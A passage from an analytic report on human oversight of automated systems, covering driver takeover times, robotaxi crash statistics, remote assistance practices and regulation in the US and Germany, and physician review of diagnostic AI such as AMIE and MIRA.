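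Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The slowest average, almost 20 seconds, was for drivers given a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to do so.

A car has to be safe with slow drivers as well as average ones, so a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not establish that it is safe. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that some people take much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers. In the meta-analysis, people also took control a full second faster the second time than the first. Drivers of a reliable car rarely have to take over, so most drivers on real roads will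 be closer to their first attempt. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. The rest used simulators, where slow drivers are in no danger.

How long people need to regain proper control is less certain. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews. According to one, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully; according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but better, so a driver who touches the wheel later may then drive more safely. In the Level 3 simulator experiment described in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, drivers had 45 seconds to take over when the automated stretch of road was about to end, and 8 seconds when something unexpected happened, such as the loss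 of a sensor.

At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 300 metres in ten. A Level 3 car has to drive safely over that distance after detecting a problem it can't handle. This is feasible when the problem is the planned end of a motorway section, but much harder when a lorry ahead sheds its load. The Uber operator's 0.2-second warning was less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

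### The minimal risk condition

If a car can drive safely for ten seconds after detecting a problem, it can often use those seconds to stop by itself. A Level 4 car must therefore be able to reach a minimal risk condition even if nobody inside responds. How it does so depends on the fault. A car with one failed sensor might pull onto the shoulder or drive slowly back to its depot, while a car that can no longer steer reliably may have to stop in its lane.

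The change lets designers plan for people who could not take over in time. A Level 4 passenger may be drunk, asleep in the back or a child, and waiting for them to respond would delay the car's stop. Even an alert adult with a driving licence would need time to go through all the steps of a takeover.

The stop can itself be dangerous, especially in a live lane, and someone then has to get the car moving again, often through remote assistance. It also protects people only from problems that the car detects. Elliot Slade's Waymo presumably did not detect a problem at the cones, and Uber's software recognised the danger to Herzberg too late. A human fallback could in principle catch such errors, since people can see cones and pedestrians for themselves. Without the human, that check is lost, though the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track show how unreliable it can be.

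### Passengers as overseers

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home late one night in 2025 and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). The 99 calls about sleeping riders in Austin suggest that he was not unusual.

Passengers who stay awake can still do very little. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a Reddit post by a Waymo rider whose car had hit a dog. As a crowd gathered, the rider had called the police, was trying to reach customer support and was "not sure what to do". The rider knew what had happened, but had no way to prevent the collision or move the car.

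The controls in a new robotaxi service show that its designers expect little of riders. On 2 December 2026, Uber and the self-driving company Motional removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas. Passengers can contact human support through the Uber app or a screen in the car, adjust the temperature and see what the car detects, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. If a robotaxi has a button for requesting that it pull over, the passenger has a limited veto, but the car still chooses where to stop and drives itself there.

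Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and now carries the public in Austin and Dallas, as Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reports. Tesla has also begun inviting individuals to buy one. Chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders on 3 December that staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely and that the software for owners to do this themselves is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Even an owner therefore cannot drive a Cybercab off a railway crossing if it gets stuck there. But the lack of controls also prevents occupants from mistaking themselves for the backup driver or grabbing the wheel when the car is right.

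Passengers aren't well placed to judge a robotaxi's safety over time either. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that its writer took five robotaxi rides in San Francisco and noticed only one apparent mistake, a minor one. He argues that this proves little, because people drive tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, and a system much worse than a human could complete a hundred rides without a visible error. A passenger who trusts the car after that many rides is in much the same position as Victor and colleagues' drivers after 30 minutes of good driving.

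### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Companies often put an employee in the car while they test it. At Tesla, that person's role now depends on the state. In California, every Tesla ride-hailing car still had a human safety driver on 5 December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). The state treats it as a chauffeured service. These drivers have a wheel and pedals and must supervise throughout, as the Uber operator was supposed to.

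According to Understanding Robots, Tesla began running a few cars in Texas with no employee on board in January 2026, while the rest carried a monitor in the passenger seat. A monitor in that seat has no pedals, so they can more easily have the car stopped than drive it. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervision by 20 August. But the monitors had not all gone, as AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists a crash that same month in which a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole in an Austin car park at 5 mph.

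Tesla's cars in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A monitor could still sit in the front passenger seat, but Tesla also reports more than 600,000 miles in the city with no monitor in the car between January and October. It reports miles without monitors in Houston and three Florida cities too. Monitors are therefore no longer standard in Tesla's service outside California, though the published mileage does not show how many cars still carry one.

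Tesla also tests Cybercab prototypes that have steering wheels, with a human driver supervising. AutoGuide lists four crashes of these cars in September 2026, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its accounts of all four, so it is impossible to tell whether the drivers could have prevented the crashes.

### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

The case against keeping a human in charge rests on how rarely driverless cars crash. The most independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's own published comparison covers five cities, with more miles and more recent driving.

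| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, about 50 million Waymo miles, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries, 271 million Waymo miles, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row's rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and the second row's from El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, since the IIHS researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo (2026) reports a 95% reduction for serious injuries or deaths. The cars rarely cause the crashes they are in. According to *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study's abstract, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91%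 less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Waymo's advantage varied widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the IIHS found Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, but the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. It applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes to account for unreported ones, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Without the correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about three-quarters lower. The figures cover only city streets, not freeways, where Slade's car went wrong. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

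Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with human drivers, some of whom are distracted or driving old cars. Much of the difference might come from automatic emergency braking. This matters when deciding whether to let a passenger drive, because the passenger would have the same modern car and whatever emergency braking it has. Waymo's software probably reduces accidents by less than 82% compared with a person driving the same car. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate figures can understate unusual failures and minor incidents.

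Tesla's record is much shorter. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026 with no injuries, and Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the lack of injuries is unlikely to be luck. But a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so Tesla's figures cannot yet show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's.

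These rates give a rough test of when a passenger should take over, assuming the car had a steering wheel. If the passenger drives as safely as the average human in Waymo's comparison, their injury crash rate is about 5.6 times Waymo's, so on average taking over makes the ride more dangerous. Taking over helps only if the car's risk at that moment is more than 5.6 times its usual level. The threshold is higher if the situation is also hard for a human driver or if the passenger needs several seconds to understand it, and lower if much of Waymo's advantage comes from equipment that would help the passenger too.

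A car that is accelerating through a work zone with the police behind it may well be above that threshold. A person could therefore do better than the car in a particular emergency even if the cars' average crash rate is low. That rate also comes from a system that includes remote assistance, so it does not show how safe the cars would be without human help. But someone who travelled ten miles a day at Waymo's crash rate would be in an injury crash about once in 400 years, and would have almost no real emergencies to learn from. In most of the moments that alarmed them, the car would be handling the situation correctly.

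A button that requests a stop is more useful to such a passenger than a steering wheel. Slade could have pressed a button without taking over the driving or knowing the way out. Pressing it by mistake on a quiet street delays the trip by a few minutes, but on a freeway it might leave the car stationary in fast traffic. How useful the button is therefore depends on whether the car can find somewhere safe to stop.

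## Remote staff who answer questions for driverless cars

When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, the person who helps it is usually in an office, often in another state and sometimes in another country. In remote assistance, this person gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. Without this help, a car stopped by an unusual road closure might have to wait for someone to come and move it.

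Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how their remote staff operate. He published the replies in one document, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora.

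### One request, step by step

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a request that goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous scene, such as an obstacle in its lane. It stays in control of the driving, whether it keeps moving or stops.
2. It sends a question, which goes to a free agent with the right training for that type of question.
3. While the agent studies the scene, the car keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds its own answer first.
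4. Otherwise the agent answers the question or suggests a path. From request to answer takes a matter of seconds on average.
5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, then uses it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

Zoox's agents see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the car's planned actions. Motional's agents receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin.

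Unlike a Level 2 driver, Waymo's agents do not watch a car continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent and less than two minutes of agent time per ride, including the time of staff who deal with police and tow trucks.

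Agents who answer questions avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that wears down attention. But they can help only if the car sends a question, and a car that has not detected a problem may not send one. Elliot Slade's Waymo presumably had not detected a problem at the cones. Waymo reduces this risk a little by having its cars sometimes send questions even when they could confidently proceed.

In the fifth step, the car can override the agent. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent therefore has less say than the driver does in endpoint action, where the driver's answer is final.

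The car's check should work well against hazards that its sensors can detect independently, like the cyclist. It protects much less when the agent is wrong about what the car could not determine, because a car that could reliably recognise a wrong answer would seldom have needed to ask the question.

### Advice, approval and remote driving

The companies' remote staff do three different jobs.

| Kind of help | What the remote person does | What the car does | Where the letters describe it |
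|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers a question or suggests a path | Works out whether and how to use the advice | Aurora, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox |
| Approval | Approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggests another | Carries it out if it can do so safely | May Mobility, Motional |
| Remote driving | Controls the car's movement directly | Limits the speed and can withhold access | Tesla, as a last resort |

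Approval is a form of accept-or-reject review in which the car usually stays put if the agent doesn't approve. For example, a Motional car that meets a blocked pick-up area stops and sends the agent a plan. The agent can approve it or suggest something else, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the queue. May Mobility's agents review choices that may take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

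The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The software has presumably learned to handle most of these obstacles, and the requests that still reach agents may be harder. Motional did not publish the total number of requests, so the percentages do not show how much less help its cars need.

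Tesla's agents can give advice, change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and restart its systems. If all that fails, they can drive it remotely. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph, and Tesla also states in its letter that direct control must begin from a standstill. The system checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an agent can move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

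Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Remote staff also help after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

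The companies stress that giving advice is not driving, but the safety specialist Phil Koopman regards all robotaxis as having remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the important question is whether the car and the remote assistant are safe enough together. The companies' distinction is useful for engineers, because a car that does its own braking can cope with a slow connection. It is less useful for judging how much influence the remote assistant has, since one word of advice can set a stationary car moving.

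### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and wait.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

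The car had correctly stopped, but the remote agent's answer led it to make a mistake. The agent probably had the skill to answer correctly, though, because any driver can recognise a school bus with flashing lights.

The NTSB has not described what the agent could see. It was a clear day, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearer the Waymo. But cars were passing between the two vehicles and could have briefly blocked the view, and a strobe light can look unlit in a single video frame. The agent may also have seen other drivers going past the bus and assumed that it was not loading, or may have pressed the wrong button.

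The question may have contributed to the mistake too. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. It also left out the consequence of the answer, whereas an agent asked "Should I drive past this bus?" has an obvious reason to check again. The NTSB has not said whether the agent knew what the car would do after a "No", or could answer "I can't tell".

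Wrongly answering "No" could have led to a child's death, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. By the reasoning of the veto inequality, the car should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay where it is.

Agents might also get used to answering "No" if most of the buses they see are not loading, much as people do when they search for rare targets. Waymo has not published how often the right answer is "Yes". It measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage them to answer quickly.

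The NTSB also has not explained why the car followed the answer. Waymo designs its cars to refuse unsafe paths, but a system that checks for collisions may classify an empty lane beside a school bus as safe. The law makes drivers wait even when the road is clear because a child might suddenly run out. The car's question was about whether that law applied, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

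A software fault had already made Waymos pass school buses without any human advice. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, almost two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

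The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of that incident. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that the agency opened its investigation in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the software update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. Waymo responded that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*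 (2026). The number of later incidents that involved a remote agent is not public.

Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. According to the company, human drivers committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. One Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that Waymo's record may be ten times worse than that of human drivers.

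Koopman also points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Without such a camera, a wrong "No" could easily go unnoticed when nobody gets hurt. Waymo records every exchange between a car and an agent, but a reviewer has to find the wrong answers among the right ones. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If the cars asked agents about 1,000 of those encounters and the agents were right 99.9% of the time, they would still give about one wrong answer a week.

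### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published at the end of March, sets out what the senator's staff learned from the letters and follow-up questions. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey argues that if cars need frequent help, they are less autonomous than the companies claim. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep the figures private because they would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are".

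Waymo replies that the raw number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. It also considers the figures a trade secret. The first point does not justify withholding the figures, since Waymo could publish both the number of requests sent and the number of answers used. The share of answers that were wrong would be more useful for oversight than either number, but the letters do not include it.

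Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff outside the United States. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey regards a US licence as basic proof that someone knows American road rules. Waymo responds that it trains these agents on the road rules where its cars drive, tests their English, screens them for drugs and checks their driving records. It leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police, to an entirely US-based team.

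The Austin incident is poor evidence against using staff overseas, because the agent was working in Michigan, although Markey's report suggests that the agent might not have had a US licence. Someone in the US or overseas could have misread the same picture or question.

Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. He sees the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The incident shows that a car can follow wrong advice into an illegal manoeuvre, but not how often cars fail to reject bad advice, because the public rarely hears about the bad advice they reject.

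According to the letters, working conditions also differ widely. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, and if an agent makes a mistake, it immediately suspends their certification until they have had further training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is some evidence of careful training and procedures, but an audit of procedures does not measure how often agents are right.

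Markey accepts that remote staff can make driverless cars safer. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the companies, he writes that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup (Markey, 2026). He has also promised a bill with standards for where the staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

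### How much delay matters

Video takes time to travel from a car to an agent. At 35 mph a car covers about 15.6 metres a second, so if the picture is 250 milliseconds old, the car is about 4 metres further on. The table uses the one-way delays from Markey's report. Aurora and Tesla gave him no figures.

| Connection | One-way delay | Distance covered at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 1.6–2.2 m |
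| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 ms | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad, median | 250 ms | 3.9 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 5.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 7.8 m |

Sending the answer back adds a similar delay on most of these connections. Markey argues that such delays could cause an agent to give outdated guidance in a dangerous situation, and that companies are setting their own limits because no federal standard exists. Waymo responds that its cars do all their own braking and swerving, so they never depend on an agent to avoid a collision.

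A 250-millisecond delay matters even less when the car has stopped, because the car is still where the picture shows it and a pedestrian walking at a normal pace moves only about 35 centimetres in that time. The agent's thinking time is a bigger problem, because in five seconds the same pedestrian walks about 7 metres and a bus can put out its stop arms. The car therefore has to check the answer against the scene when the answer arrives. Compared with the thinking time, the extra tenth of a second each way to the Philippines makes little difference, whether or not the car is moving.

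In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection could have misled the agent in Austin. That seems unlikely. The Waymo had already stopped for the bus, and four other cars passed before the agent answered, so a picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown the signals.

Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because the person has to see the effect of each movement before making the next. Markey's report cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters much more for Tesla's direct control than for Waymo's questions and answers. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph. The low limit keeps this distance short, but 1.3 metres is still enough to hit someone standing close to the car. If the connection fails,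 companies generally have the car bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

### Rules for remote staff

Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. However, NHTSA has exempted Zoox from some vehicle standards, and according to Zoox's letter, the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. California also has rules for remote staff. Zoox trains its staff to meet requirements of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nuro reports that the department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits.

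Germany has gone further by giving the remote person a legal role. A 2021 reform created the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, for driverless cars in approved areas. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the reform's starting points. Another is supervision that fits the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty written when every moving vehicle had a driver.

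Sections 1d to 1f of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909, as amended in May 2026) set out how the supervisor and the car work together. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can only get round it by crossing a solid line.

1. The car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it must put itself into a minimal risk condition.
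2. It proposes possible manoeuvres, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the manoeuvre. They must release it if the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The car then carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

If the car cannot handle a situation for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the car's proposals. The car must check the manoeuvre, and if it would endanger people, the car must reject it and go into a minimal risk condition. German law therefore requires the kind of machine veto that American companies describe in their letters. The veto does not cover every breach of traffic law, which makes sense because a release is often meant to permit a breach.

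The German procedure avoids two possible problems with the question in Austin. The supervisor judges a particular manoeuvre, so they know what the car will do if they approve it. And if they cannot judge the situation from the data, they have no duty to release the car. But a supervisor who misread the picture could still approve a dangerous manoeuvre, and the car might not detect the danger.

The supervisor does not have to watch the car all the time. They must switch off the autonomous driving function at once if the car signals that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers immediately whenever the car enters a minimal risk condition. Passengers can also switch off the function at any time, and the car must then stop in the safest place it can. In Germany, Slade would have had a legal right to a car with such a control.

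The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper, usually its operator, to record when and how often supervisors release manoeuvres, the commands the car receives from outside, and connection details such as delay. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these records when it needs them for its work. German regulators can obtain much of what the seven American companies would not tell Markey, although a count of releases does not show how many were mistakes.

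To get an operating area approved under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV)* (2022), a vehicle's keeper must prove that supervisors can always authorise manoeuvres and switch off the autonomous function there. The keeper must also submit each supervisor's criminal record certificate and driving records.

The technical supervisor must be a natural person. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, proposes letting a company or other organisation hold the role and divide the work among its staff. Bitkom expects that this would make large fleets easier to run. A team could send a difficult scene to its most experienced member, or have a second person check a risky release. But if one employee looks at the pictures and another approves the manoeuvre, the one approving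 it may know less about the scene than a single supervisor would.

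## Physicians who review the decisions of AI doctors

A physician who reviews an AI doctor's decisions has usually trained for the kind of work the AI does, but may still be unable to do the particular task. A family doctor may have to approve a treatment plan for a rare skin disease they last read about as a student. A specialist may have two minutes to review a case that would take them half an hour to work out. A physician who only reads a chat between an AI system and a patient cannot hear that the patient is short of breath or press on the place that hurts.

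Each of these physicians can reject the AI's decision and turn to a good fallback, such as a colleague, a longer appointment or an examination. But they first have to notice that something may be wrong.

### An AI takes the history and a physician signs

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and works out a diagnosis. Medical regulations generally require a licensed professional to answer for diagnoses and treatment plans. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which cannot give a patient medical advice until a physician approves it. A consultation goes like this:

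1. The system asks the patient about their symptoms and history. A separate AI component checks each message before the patient sees it and removes any individual medical advice.
2. Once the system has enough information, it summarises what the patient has told it, asks them to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
3. It writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
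4. A physician reads the note next to the full transcript and edits the note or the message if necessary.
5. The physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, because nothing reaches the patient without a physician's authorisation. The physician can also rewrite the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. They can review it hours later, whereas a general practitioner must rate each reply from a chatbot made by the health company Alan within 15 minutes.

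In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario with guardrailed AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, roles that often involve working under a physician's supervision. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold medical advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Another 19 physicians graded the results, and an AI grader compared the diagnoses with the correct ones.

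| | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis was right | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Graders rated the reviewed consultation favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

The last row matters most for oversight. The graders judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues point out that good drafts have more room to get worse than to get better. Some of the 13 may also be differences of opinion rather than errors, since the reviewers and the graders had the same median experience, 12 years. Even so, the reviewers did not reliably improve AMIE's diagnoses, although they were senior to the clinicians AMIE had outperformed.

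Reviewers who doubted AMIE's diagnosis could have requested a follow-up consultation instead of rewriting it. They requested one in only 4 cases, although AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11. Sending the message in the other cases was not necessarily a mistake, because a patient may still get the right test when the leading diagnosis is wrong.

Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers did better with another type of error, consistently correcting notes that did not match the conversation. AMIE made these errors about as often as the clinicians misremembered their own conversations. In one case it left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The transcript was on the same screen as the notes, so a reviewer could find the mistake by comparing the two texts, much as Ki and colleagues' participants did with back-translations.

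A transcript is less useful when the AI did not ask an important question. AMIE covered 64% of the "red flag" symptoms that the scenarios' writers considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician would not ask about every red flag, but a reviewer who wants to know about one that was not covered has to ask the patient. In interviews, reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care.

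Physicians took about 60% as long to review one of AMIE's consultations as physicians in an earlier study took to conduct a text consultation themselves. At that rate, a physician could handle about two-thirds more patients. But the work was tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and a physician doing it all day might start to skim.

The experiment probably makes the clinicians look worse than they are. Physicians learn to form a diagnosis while they talk to a patient, but these physicians had to withhold their diagnoses and communicate by text, with no training in the format. The reviewers had no special training either. The cases were artificial, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

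### Whether the reviewer knows better than the AI

AMIE's reviewers could not order tests during the interview or examine anyone. MIRA, a more ambitious system, manages a whole emergency visit in a simulated hospital record, from taking the history to ordering scans, prescribing drugs and booking surgery. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Nature, 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on real cases from a Boston hospital. Another AI system played each patient, using the written history to answer questions.

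MIRA and two groups of physicians each worked through the same 311 cases, which covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 87.8% of cases. Four board-certified physicians averaged 78.1%, and a group of six physicians, four of them still in specialist training, averaged 71.1%.

No physician reviewed MIRA's decisions in this comparison, but the results suggest what a reviewer could contribute. Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with the board-certified physicians case by case. The accuracy figures and the p-value they published are consistent with only one breakdown of the 311 cases:

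| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

If these physicians had diagnosed every case themselves and rejected MIRA's answer whenever it differed from their own, they would have caught at least 18 of its 38 errors (47%) and rejected 48 of its 273 correct answers (about 18%). The number of errors caught could be higher because, in some of the other 20 cases, the physicians may have given a different wrong answer from MIRA's.

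If the physicians had then replaced MIRA's answers with their own, accuracy would have fallen from 87.8% to 78.1%. If they had ordered a further test or asked a colleague, then by the veto inequality the review would have been worthwhile whenever an error was more than about 3.7 times as bad as the resulting delay. But this kind of review saves no time, because the physician also has to work through the whole case. A physician who saw MIRA's answer first would be quicker but might catch fewer errors.

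MIRA's lead over physicians may be smaller in a real hospital. The simulated patients answered more clearly than many sick people do, and the cases came from a database that could have been in the underlying model's training data. The physicians also worked in unfamiliar software that listed 246 laboratory tests one by one, without the standard panels that hospitals use, which is more of a burden for a busy person than for an AI. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had done, while the board-certified physicians requested 28%.

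A physician could easily catch some of MIRA's mistakes without working out the diagnosis again. A board-certified physician who checked 468 of its prescriptions found 15 with the wrong route, such as a tablet where the patient needed an injection, and 11 with the wrong dose. Ferber and colleagues recommend that physicians supervise systems like MIRA for now.

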